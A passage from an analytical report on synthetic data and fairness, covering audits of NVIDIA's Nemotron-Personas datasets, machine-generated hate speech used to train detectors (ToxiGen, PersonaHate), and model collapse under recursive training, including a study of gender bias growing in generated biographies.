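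NVIDIA had disclosed a related simplification in its documentation. The statistical model treats sex, income, education and field of study as independent influences on a persona's occupation, and ignores combined effects, such as that of being a woman with an engineering degree. Sex can still influence occupation in such a model, so the simplification doesn't fully explain why the link is so weak. Bae also points out that the share of women ranges from 25% to 59% across the classes, which rules out completely separate assignment of sex and occupation.

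Field of study was more weakly associated with occupation among the personas (0.080) than in a survey of recent graduates (0.236). In that survey, 83% of education graduates worked in professional jobs, compared with 40% of the personas with education degrees. The survey dates from 2018 and covers only young graduates, so the two groups aren't fully comparable. But several of the gaps grew when Bae restricted the personas to university graduates aged 23 to 26.

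The personas clearly underrepresent men in military service. South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, the figure was 1.1% for men aged 19 to 25 and peaked at 1.7% for those aged 31 to 35. The age bands differ, and Bae had to estimate the real rate from several sources. But even if no man aged 23 to 25 were serving, about 15% of men aged 19 to 25 would be on active duty. A developer who generates conversations with these young men will rarely include a conscript.

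The set passed other tests. Names fitted the years in which people were born, and marital status varied with sex roughly as it should. It also passed on employment by sex and age, although too few of its older people were in the labor force: 44% of men aged 60 and over, compared with 58% in official data, and 28% of women, compared with 41%. The real gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because Bae counted job seekers as outside the labor force and official figures include them. Cramér's V didn't detect the gaps because it measures the strength of an association, not which groups are too high or too low.

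Bae also checked NVIDIA's sets for six other countries in less detail, with mixed results. In the US set, the share of women among construction laborers was 46.5 percentage points too high and 12.5 times the official figure. That works out to about half of the imaginary laborers being women, compared with about 4% of real ones, which is almost exactly what assigning sex and occupation separately would produce. The Brazilian and French sets had few such errors, but Bae could compare them only in broad job categories, which tend to conceal differences.

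None of these tests covered ethnicity. If a minority is concentrated in a few jobs because employers exclude it from others, assigning ethnicity and job separately would spread its members evenly across all jobs, as it does with women. The audits don't show whether NVIDIA's datasets do this.

### Was the balance intended?

If 39% of managers in a dataset are women, the developer may have wanted to avoid stereotypes, or the statistical model may have lost the link between sex and occupation. Bae points out that the data would look identical either way. The possible causes include a deliberate choice by NVIDIA, a default setting in its software, and the post-training of Gemma 4, the Google model that wrote the Korean descriptions. Outsiders would need to see the statistical model's structure, its settings and some logs of the generation process to tell these causes apart.

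The other errors make an accident seem more likely. Someone aiming for gender equality would have no reason to remove conscripts from the army or education graduates from professional jobs. Still, different errors may have different causes, and Bae leaves the question open.

For people who use the data, their purpose matters more than the intention behind it. A developer writing practice conversations for a chatbot may be glad to have many women managers. A researcher who surveys the same personas about promotion at work would simulate a country where women are nearly 40% of managers instead of 19%, and might conclude that women face few obstacles. That is a form of sanitizing, because the inequality disappears from the data even though no one described it falsely. Bae accepts the Korean set for testing software and varying prompts, but advises against using it to estimate how many women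 work in an occupation or what Koreans think.

A chatbot trained on such data might also learn the wrong pattern. In a small experiment, Bae trained a model further on the Korean personas and gave it a Korean test of social bias. Its scores changed, but less than they did after training on Korean or English Wikipedia. Bae considers this weak evidence, and the experiment doesn't show how personas affect a model like Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers used them at many points in its training.

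### False confidence and missing consent

Whitney and Norman's *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warned of two risks before NVIDIA released its first persona set. One is "diversity-washing", a superficial answer to valid criticism of who a dataset includes. In one of their examples, from facial recognition, Microsoft generated 100,000 synthetic faces from scans of 511 real people, only 30 of them Black men. However many faces of Black men the collection contains, all are variations on those 30. Whitney and Norman describe this as statistical diversity without representational diversity.

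The criticism only partly applies to NVIDIA's collection. The demographic records are much better than the faces because they follow figures for whole populations. NVIDIA also publishes some of its simplifying assumptions, which suggests it isn't trying to deceive users. But a language model writes the descriptions, and it may have as little information about a small group as those 30 scans provided. Census data includes the number of elderly women in a rural district but not what they talk about.

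The size of the collection can also lead people to trust it too much. In the Korean set, 89,215 of the million records fall into groups of fewer than five, when grouped by sex, age band, province, education and occupation. Someone who looks up such a group may take three or four imaginary people as representative of it.

People who use Nemotron-Personas may not check how well it represents the population. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies from leading AI conferences that tested language models with personas. Only 35% of the studies discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% aimed to cover an undefined "general population". Gender appeared in 25 of the studies and race or ethnicity in 17, but disability appeared in only 5 and sexual orientation in 3. A third reused an existing dataset without changing it. The studies predate NVIDIA's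 first release, so they don't show how people use its collection, but researchers with these habits could easily treat a match with the census as proof that a dataset represents everyone.

The second risk Whitney and Norman identify, which Kapania and colleagues also raise, is that synthetic data lets developers avoid asking for consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made several companies delete models trained on data they collected deceptively. If a company trains on synthetic data instead, it becomes harder to trace whose data it originally used, and the commission may no longer have grounds to act.

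NVIDIA presents the absence of real people as an advantage, promising "zero PII risk" (personally identifiable information) in *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025). This promise is mostly convincing for the demographic records, because they come from published totals. The legal argument also has little force here, since the audits contain no evidence that NVIDIA obtained its statistics by deception.

Still, the datasets draw on real people's data. The names in the Indian set come from electoral rolls, which people join to vote. The Korean set draws partly on private data from the company NAVER Cloud, which Bae could not inspect. Greco and colleagues themselves caution against assuming that synthetic data is private, because a pipeline that uses real records can leak details from those records.

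Whitney and Norman's broader objection is that people lose their say over how others represent them. This applies more clearly here, because a community that dislikes its portrayal has no individual complaint to make. NVIDIA involves outsiders to some extent. It calls its Brazilian set "co-designed", and Greco and colleagues mention regional reviews and five development partners, but don't say whether any of them represent minorities.

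### Unaudited descriptions

No published audit appears to have examined how the written descriptions portray ethnic or religious minorities. Bae tested the demographic records and explicitly did not assess whether the personas are culturally plausible. Song and Hong also studied only the records. Bae cites a comparison of the collection with the World Values Survey, but that comparison concerns attitudes, not how the descriptions portray minorities.

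It is unclear whether NVIDIA's instruction to avoid stereotypes works. It might help that the model can base each description on a job, a place and a personality, and that it is given the person's name. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, names produced fewer stereotypes than group labels. But the pipeline also calls for everyone's cultural background, and in *A Tale of Two Identities* a fuller profile did not remove every stereotype.

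An auditor could compare descriptions of people who share a job, age and region but whose names suggest different backgrounds, and use the marked-words method to find the words that distinguish them. For India, using the religion field in the extended version would be more reliable than guessing from names. Members of each group would then need to read a sample, because a word count can show that Muslim personas mention prayer more often than Hindu ones, but not whether they mention it more often than Muslims do when describing themselves.

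## Generated hate speech used to train hate-speech detectors

Developers also deliberately generate hostile text about minorities to train software that recognizes hate speech. This text draws on what a model has learned about prejudice and is meant to help protect the groups that the model often misrepresents. Online platforms use such detectors to find abuse, and AI developers use similar ones to filter training data, though these filters can also remove harmless text in a minority dialect.

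### What detectors get wrong

A detector learns from texts labeled hateful or harmless. In text collected from the web, minorities often come up because someone is attacking them. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, cite an earlier collection in which over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A detector trained on such a collection can score well by treating the word "Jewish" as a sign of toxicity, and will then flag harmless posts by or about Jewish people. Some detectors flagged the sentence "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

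Detectors also make the opposite mistake and miss insults that contain no slurs or swearwords. Such insults are hard to collect because researchers often find hateful posts by searching for offensive words.

Both problems are worse for groups that rarely appear in the data. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) notes that detectors are typically less accurate on attacks against these groups, and that nobody had built a dataset specifically for prejudice against disabled or older people.

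### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 groups: Black, Asian, Chinese, Native American, Latino, Mexican, Jewish, Muslim, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. They showed the model a few example sentences about a group, either all harmless or all toxic, and it wrote another in the same style. For about 5% of the statements, they used a method that steers the model toward text an existing detector would misjudge.

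The dataset contains roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements about each group, so a group's name alone doesn't help a detector predict whether a statement is toxic. By the researchers' count, 98.2% of the statements contain no slurs or profanity.

Three crowd workers rated each of 792 test statements. For 90.5% of the statements, most raters thought a person had written them. In 55% of cases, all three agreed on whether the statement was toxic, harmless or ambiguous, and in 93%, at least two agreed.

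The researchers then trained two existing detectors on the collection and tested them on three sets of human-written text. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
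|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (human) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (human) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate (human) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen (generated) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both detectors improved on every set, so training on generated text helped them detect real hate speech. But they gained at least 0.36 on GPT-3's text and at most 0.19 on text written by people. Much of what they learned was specific to how GPT-3 expresses prejudice, or to the examples it imitated.

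### Labels assigned before the text existed

ToxiGen labels its training statements according to the examples in the GPT-3 prompt, so a statement generated from toxic examples is labeled toxic regardless of its content. Hartvigsen and colleagues checked this method by having raters judge another 8,960 statements. The raters judged only 58% of the statements generated from toxic examples in the ordinary way to be toxic, and 90% of those generated from harmless examples to be harmless. The abstract reports that annotators labeled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech, but this seems to cover only statements they had already judged toxic, since they rated just 30% of the test set harmful.

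Most of these errors label acceptable statements as toxic. For every 100 statements generated from toxic examples, about 42 were not clearly toxic, and for every 100 generated from harmless ones, about 90 were harmless. Nearly a third of the acceptable statements about minorities (42 of 132) are therefore labeled toxic, and a detector trained on them partly relearns the mistake that ToxiGen was meant to correct. The labels are still informative, because about 85% of the toxic statements are labeled correctly, which probably explains why the detectors improved.

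Later researchers have handled the problem in different ways. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) calls ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" and replaces them, along with those of four other datasets. People labeled just over 10,000 of the nearly 300,000 examples, and models labeled the rest. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) uses only the ToxiGen statements that people had rated. Its rule classifies 3,774 of these 9,900 statements (38%) as hateful, so this subset is no longer balanced.

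*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, kept only statements whose original label matched a confident score from a classifier. This removes many errors, but probably also the subtlest insults, which a classifier is least sure about.

The statements don't always concern the intended group, either. In the larger check, about 30% of the statements generated in the ordinary way contained no reference to that group, according to all three raters. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) kept only statements whose raters all agreed on the group, which reduced the set from about 10,000 to 6,541.

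Most of the raters did not belong to the groups. Of the 51 who took part, 57% were white, and the other percentages correspond to about five Black, two Hispanic, two Asian and three LGBTQ+ people. Hartvigsen and colleagues give no figures for religion or disability. They also describe a statement that thanked a misogynistic online movement. The raters judged the statement harmless, probably because they did not know the movement was misogynistic.

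Researchers still use ToxiGen. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used its prompts to test a method for making models' output less toxic.

### Rewriting real posts

A model can rewrite real hateful posts instead of inventing new ones. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli found in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?* (2024) that training on rewritten posts seemed to make detectors more reliable on datasets they had not trained on. The rewriting also made it impossible to find the original posts online, which protects the people who wrote them or appear in them.

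*Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2024) examined the rewritten posts, using 3,500 hand-labeled examples. Training on paraphrases again improved detectors' performance on unfamiliar data. But the balance of hateful and harmless posts among the paraphrases differed drastically from that of the originals. The paraphrases also mentioned specific identity groups much less often, and attacks on people for a combination of identities were rarer.

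Models that write as disabled people leave out much of the hardship. A model that paraphrases an insult may similarly soften it so much that the label "hateful" no longer fits. If the paraphrase also drops the name of the group, the detector can't learn from it what people say about that group.

A detector's overall score can rise even when its accuracy on posts about one group falls. Suppose 5% of test posts concern disabled people. If accuracy on those posts falls from 70% to 50% while accuracy on all other posts rises from 80% to 83%, overall accuracy rises from 79.5% to about 81.4%. Only separate scores for each group would reveal the loss. Casula and Tonelli (2025) calculated such scores in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* and found that performance can differ greatly between groups. They also found that simpler ways of creating extra training examples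 sometimes worked better than language models.

The case for synthetic data is stronger in languages with few labeled examples. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) adapted English examples to Hindi and Vietnamese, changing the groups they attacked. Detectors trained on the adapted examples did about as well as those trained on the few real examples available, and sometimes better.

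### PersonaHate

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger collection, written in the voices of imaginary speakers, in *PersonaHate*. They selected hostile posts written between 2016 and 2019 on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extremism, and had GPT-4o describe the kind of person who would write each one. After removing near-duplicates, they added 200,000 general-purpose personas from a public collection and chose 2,285 that were as different from one another as possible. Eight models then used these personas to write short positive and negative statements about each of 34 groups, producing 791,283 usable texts.

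Six automated judges labeled the texts. A text counted as hateful if at least four judges labeled it hateful, and 13.9% of the texts met that threshold. The researchers used these labels to select a training set of 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for every group.

Human annotators flagged 3.2% of a sample of 400 personas as stereotypical. These personas are the imagined authors of hateful posts, not members of the groups they attack, so the figure suggests that GPT-4o rarely caricatured 4chan users. It does not measure whether the generated insults resemble those that Muslims or disabled people face.

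Three people judged each item in the human checks. Zhang and colleagues do not say who the judges were, how they were recruited, or whether any belonged to the groups concerned.

### How reliable are the automated judges?

The automated labels matched the majority label from three human annotators on 87% of another 400 texts. They matched on 98% of the 281 texts where all three annotators agreed. These figures imply that they matched the majority on about 72 of the other 119 texts, or 61%, where guessing would match about half. Annotators are likely to disagree most often about the veiled insults that detectors already handle badly.

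Four of the six judges were models that had also written some of the texts, and the other two were existing moderation tools. If at least half of them fail to recognize an insult, it enters the collection as harmless, and a detector trained on the collection learns the same mistake. The collection labels 87,602 texts as harmless even though two or three judges considered them hateful. How often this happened varied by group.

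| Group | Labeled hateful (four or more votes) | Contested (two or three votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 5,515 | 1,818 |
| Muslims | 4,981 | 2,198 |
| People with physical disabilities | 3,782 | 2,995 |
| People with mental health problems | 1,732 | 2,938 |
| Nonbinary people | 1,338 | 3,771 |

There are almost three contested texts about nonbinary people for every hateful one. The models may have written milder texts about them, or the judges may be worse at recognizing hostility toward them. The vote counts don't show which explanation is right, but nonbinary people could tell by reading the texts.

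The researchers chose the four-vote threshold because it worked best on HateXplain, a set of human-labeled posts whose labels are also disputed. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a detector disagreed with 597 of 1,922 of those labels. Two specialists reviewed the disagreements and found problems in 335 of them. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group.

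### Do the detectors improve?

DeBERTa-v3, a small general-purpose language model, was trained to detect hate speech using only PersonaHate and reached an average F1 of 77.5% on four benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6% without special training but was nearly a hundred times slower in the researchers' setup. The result is useful for platforms that have to check millions of posts cheaply.

One of the benchmarks in the average, HateBenchSet, consists of generated text. DeBERTa-v3 scored 88.9% on it and averaged 73.7% on the three human-written benchmarks. Separating generated from human-written text also changes the results for models further trained on PersonaHate. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points.

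| Model | All four benchmarks | Generated text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +4.3 | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +2.7 | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +2.1 | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +0.5 | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.7 | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The first four models were already hate-speech or toxicity detectors, and nearly all their improvement was on generated text. Cardiff-RoBERTa became slightly worse on human-written text. However, its earlier training on 13 hate-speech datasets may have included some of the test posts and inflated its original score. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, improved equally on both kinds of text. PersonaHate therefore seems most useful for developers who don't yet have a good detector.

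The evidence on individual minorities comes entirely from generated text. Zhang and colleagues tested a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, on the 12 groups in HateBenchSet for which it did badly. Training on PersonaHate raised its average F1 for these groups from 28% to 80%, and its F1 for people with physical disabilities from 10% to 76%. Training only on texts about the group being tested raised the average to 56%, which suggests that examples about one group help with others, although these training sets were about 30 times smaller. It is unknown whether the model would improve as much on real posts attacking disabled people.

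Developers can also generate data quickly when new forms of hate appear. With 540 new examples about topics such as vaccines, the Capitol riot and older people, Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score on a benchmark covering those topics rose from 61.0% to 76.7%. For prejudice against older people, it rose from 49.8% to 68.5%.

### Human labor and a model's idea of prejudice

Generating the PersonaHate texts took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on graphics processors, not including the automated labeling. If three people had labeled every text at ten seconds each, they would have spent about 6,600 hours reading texts, many of them abusive. Automated labeling spares people this work, which is a substantial benefit.

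Synthetic data still requires human annotation. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), which tested models as annotators on 1,200 ToxiGen statements, reports 27,450 human annotations in that collection, an average of more than 500 for each of the 51 workers. Those ratings were needed to find out how many of the labels were wrong.

Publishing the data is also risky, because the same methods can produce abuse at scale. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the models they used were already public. They released their code and part of the training set.

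Detectors trained on generated hate speech learn prejudice as a few models express it. Commercial models refused many of the PersonaHate requests and seldom wrote anything hateful when they complied, so five small open models, each with at most nine billion parameters, wrote about 95% of the hateful texts. Their imaginary speakers were drawn partly from posts on one English-language forum, all at least seven years old. A detector trained on this material may miss an insult that started on another platform last year, or one that only members of the targeted group would recognize.

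Developers could reduce this risk by having people read the texts on which the automated judges disagree. If three people read each of these 87,602 texts at the same speed, the work would take about 730 hours in total, a ninth of the time needed for the whole collection. Members of the targeted groups would be the best readers, but such texts are also most likely to hurt them, so developers would have to pay them properly and let them stop whenever they wanted.

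## Retraining a model on its own biographies

Developers can train a model on generated text, use it to write the training text for its successor, and repeat this over several rounds. Researchers call this recursive training. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are already trained partly on personas that language models wrote. A distortion in one round's text can pass into the next model, which may add distortions of its own.

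Recursive training can also cause model collapse, in which models first lose rare content and later produce text that barely resembles the original data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argue that a model must keep modeling rare events to be fair, because "such events are often relevant to marginalized groups".

### How a rare form disappears

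Suppose a grammatical form from a minority dialect occurs in one text in 1,000. A model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. Each text has a 99.9% chance of not containing the form, so the chance that none of them contains it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

If a developer trains the next model only on these 1,000 texts, that model has no example of the form and may never produce it.

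A form that survives the first round can still vanish in a later one. If every round works the same way, a form that starts with one occurrence has a 53% chance of disappearing within two rounds and a 73% chance within five. A form that starts with ten occurrences has only about a 4% chance of disappearing within five rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) similarly shows mathematically that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original text.

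Chance leaves a rare form's share unchanged on average, because the few cases in which the form spreads offset the many in which it declines. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the process goes on long enough, a single form takes over completely, and each form's chance of taking over equals its original share. A form with a 0.1% share therefore has a 0.1% chance of taking over and a 99.9% chance of vanishing.

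Unlike a model that only copies counts, real language models can combine familiar pieces into forms missing from their latest training text, and they usually start with knowledge from earlier training. But developers often generate text in ways that favor likely words, which removes rare forms faster than chance alone would.

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on continuations of Wikipedia articles generated by the previous round's model. They generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence of words instead of drawing words at random, so the experiment probably exaggerates the loss of rare content. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round,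 performance fell only slightly. However, these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole improvement.

### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that new text on the web does not usually replace old text. They trained successive small language models on children's stories in two ways. In the first, each model's stories replaced the previous training set, and errors on test stories increased from round to round. In the second, they added each model's stories to the originals and all earlier generations, and errors stayed level or fell. When they gave the first method as much generated text as the second, errors increased more slowly but still increased.

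They also proved a similar result for a simple statistical model that fits a straight line to data. Suppose the first round adds one unit of error. If the data is replaced each round, every round adds another unit, so the total after *n* rounds is *n*. If the data accumulates, round *i* adds only 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as the original data. The language experiment therefore shows the value of keeping the original text, not of human writing in particular.

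A low average error can also hide the loss of minor features. In a test with photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses or other accessories. The dialect form could fade in the same way. If the developer keeps the original 1,000 texts, the one example of the form stays in the data. But if no later model reproduces it, five rounds of 1,000 new texts each reduce its share from one in 1,000 to one in 6,000.

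Researchers disagree about how well mixing real and generated data protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists despite mixing, and suggests that developers may need fresh real data in every round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a model trained on accumulated data ended up worse than one trained only on real data. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues counts only unlimited growth in error as collapse, so a model can avoid collapse and still get worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the proportion of real data has to stay high enough, but this is hard to control when nobody knows which web pages a model wrote.

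### How much web text is generated

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use to train models, and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on government and educational sites.

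Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* found significant signs of AI authorship on 9% of English-language pages in June 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages two months later. Pew used a single detector without the correction applied by Visokay and colleagues, who also counted text that a model had only edited. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new websites and found that about 35% were at least partly generated by mid-2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, that study confirmed only two of six suspected effects on the web: a narrower range of meaning and a more positive tone. Audits of generated personas and social media posts found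 the same two effects.

Most older pages are still online, so training on the whole web is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. The situation may be worse for some minority languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English contain generated text, but this is an average across all other languages, which hides extreme cases such as the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Detectors are also less reliable outside English. One of the researchers' two detectors caught only 15% of generated text in a multilingual test, so they used it only on pages with English text. None of these studies measured how much of the text about a particular minority is generated.

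### Five rounds of biographies

Losing rare forms is different from strengthening a stereotype about a large group. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether recursive training increases bias about gender and occupation. They took 27,752 biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection of real online biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. They included equal numbers for each of 28 professions but did not balance gender within professions. In the test data, about 91% of the nurses are women and 90% of the rappers are men.

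The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on these human biographies. The model then wrote new biographies, which they used to train the next model, and so on for five rounds. They compared two ways of training.

- **Continued training:** each round starts with the model from the previous round, so changes build up in the model as well as in the text.
- **Restarted training:** the latest model writes the new biographies, but training starts again from the same early model. The paper describes that model in one place as the original Qwen and in another as the version trained on human biographies.

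The researchers also compared two ways of generating text. In seeded generation, the model receives the first 30 tokens of a real biography and writes the rest. In few-shot generation, it receives three real biographies from the same profession and writes a complete new one. The seeded sets keep the human-written openings, so nearly half of their text is human-written in every round.

In one printed example, a real dietitian's biography mentions Italian cooking, Pilates and four children, and says she doesn't believe in diets. Given the same opening, the model from the fourth round described a clinical dietitian who advises clients on "weight loss management". This resembles the flattening found in generated personas, although a single biography can't establish a trend.

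### The equal-opportunity gap

The main measure of bias is the equal-opportunity gap, which shows whether a model recognizes men and women in the same profession equally often.

1. Give the model a real nurse's biography and ask whether "nurse" or "physician" describes the person better.
2. Calculate the percentage of male nurses and of female nurses that the model identifies as nurses.
3. Subtract the women's percentage from the men's.
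4. Do the same for the other 27 professions, each paired with a similar one. Square the 28 differences, average them and take the square root.

Suppose the test includes 50 male nurses and 500 female nurses. The model correctly identifies 25 of the men (50%) and 465 of the women (93%), so the difference for nurses is −43 percentage points. It labels the other 25 men as physicians. If the model were used to sort job applications, it would overlook many of the men who apply for nursing jobs.

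Squaring gives large differences extra weight. If the only other profession were accounting, with a difference of 1 point, the overall gap would be √((43² + 1²)/2), or about 30, whereas a simple average would be 22. Squaring also removes any minus signs, so the overall gap can't show whether the differences match the usual stereotypes.

### What happened to the gap

In the run with continued training and seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.14% to 32.08%. The table shows the gap for all four runs and for a control in which the researchers kept training on the same human biographies. The control's first model is the same as the other runs' round 0 model, so the control ends at round 4.

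| Round | Continued, seeded | Continued, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 | 12.57 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 | none |

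All 20 models trained on generated text had a larger gap than the round 0 model, and all four models given more human text had a smaller one. This comparison, which appears only in the paper's appendix, is the best evidence that generated text increased the bias.

The human biographies also widened Qwen's gap, from 10.32 before any training on biographies to 13.18. This accounted for about a third of the total increase in the continued, seeded run.

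Two professions account for much of the rest. In that run, the difference for nurses widened from −8.75 to −42.75 points, and the difference for attorneys, whom the model had to distinguish from paralegals, widened from 20.50 to 48.95 points in favor of men. Without these two, the overall gap would have risen only from 13.0 to 15.6. Still, the difference widened in 20 of the 28 professions.

Some of the changes look like noise. The difference for physicians was 5 points in round 3, 44 in round 4 and 12 in round 5. For people who work as models, the difference favored women by 21 points in round 4 and men by 24 in round 5. Proskurina and colleagues list software engineers among the professions where an existing association grew stronger, but the difference changed from 5 points in favor of women to 6 in favor of men. They do not report repeating any run with a different random seed, so it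 is unclear how much these figures would vary by chance.

### Does bias appear before collapse?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before standard measures show serious damage, an effect they call fairness collapse. Part of their evidence is that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap widened.

But the study measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so a falling score may only mean that the generated biographies became more predictable, which is itself a sign of collapse. Perplexity also fell in the control, to 12.01, as the model was repeatedly trained on the same biographies. Shumailov and colleagues tested their models on real text that was not in the training data, and perplexity rose.

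The decline on MMLU is also weak evidence of collapse in this experiment. By round 4, the score had fallen to 33.82% in the continued, seeded run and to 34.57% in the control. Repeated training on a small set of biographies seems to have caused nearly all the decline, whoever wrote them.

In the continued, seeded run, the gap rose by 2.7 points in round 1, while the MMLU score hardly changed. The gap then stayed nearly level until round 4, by which time the model had lost a fifth of its original MMLU score. The restarted runs support the paper's conclusion better. With seeded generation, the gap reached 17.51 in round 1 with no loss on MMLU, and the MMLU score was still 39.14% after five rounds.

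In the few-shot run with continued training, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell to 13.45, but the MMLU score fell to 24.63%, about the 25% that random guessing would give on a test with four options. A model that chose between "nurse" and "physician" at random would recognize half of the men and half of the women, so its gap would be zero. An auditor who looked only at the gap might conclude that the model had become fairer when it had become less able to do the task.

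Other measures of bias gave mixed results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical one of two nearly identical sentences. On its gender pairs, the continued, seeded run started at 57.81%, rose to 61.25% and ended at 55.63%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 320 pairs, which would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so these changes may be due to chance.

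The SoFA bias score, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the gender mentioned, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. The researchers do not report SoFA scores for the control, so training on human biographies might also have raised them. It did raise another measure, the difference in how well the model predicted men's and women's biographies. That difference grew from 0.093 to 0.103 in the control and to 0.106 by round 4 of the continued, seeded run.

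### Why the gap might grow

The chance loss of rare forms cannot explain this result. The collection has about 990 nurses, and if about 9% of them are men, as in the test data, around 90 male nurses would have to disappear by chance.

The sampling temperature is a more likely contributor. The researchers generated the biographies at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. If a model assigns "she" a probability of 80% at some point in a nurse's biography, it writes "she" about 82% of the time at this temperature. If each successor learned its predecessor's rate perfectly, the share would reach 91% in the fifth set of biographies. A real opening often establishes the person's gender, but the temperature also affects every word that follows, including words that the model associates with women. The experiment didn't compare different temperatures, so this explanation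 is untested.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto found that how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. A temperature below 1 makes the outputs less like those samples.

### Feedback loops in images

Similar loops occur when models label data instead of writing it. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied both kinds with images in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. In one setup, each model learned from labels its predecessor had assigned. In another, a series of image generators also learned from one another's pictures. When both loops ran together on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the share of the gender group treated as the minority eventually fell to zero.

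A developer might not notice such a loop. When the researchers scored each model against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and no unfairness appeared, because both models made the same mistakes. Only a comparison with the original data revealed the problem. Measuring perplexity on a model's own training text has the same weakness.

Wyllie and colleagues also tested STAR, a form of corrective sampling based on algorithmic reparation. This is the idea that a system should help make up for past discrimination instead of treating unequal groups identically. For each batch of training images, STAR sets an equal quota for every combination of group and label. It fills the quotas from a slightly larger pool and, if a combination runs short, fills the remaining places at random.

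Suppose STAR fills a batch of 100 images from a pool of 125, with a quota of 25 for each of four combinations. If one combination makes up 4% of the pool, only five such images are available. STAR uses all five, which raises that combination's share from 4% of the pool to 5% of the batch. The gain can build up over several rounds, but only if the generator keeps producing such images.

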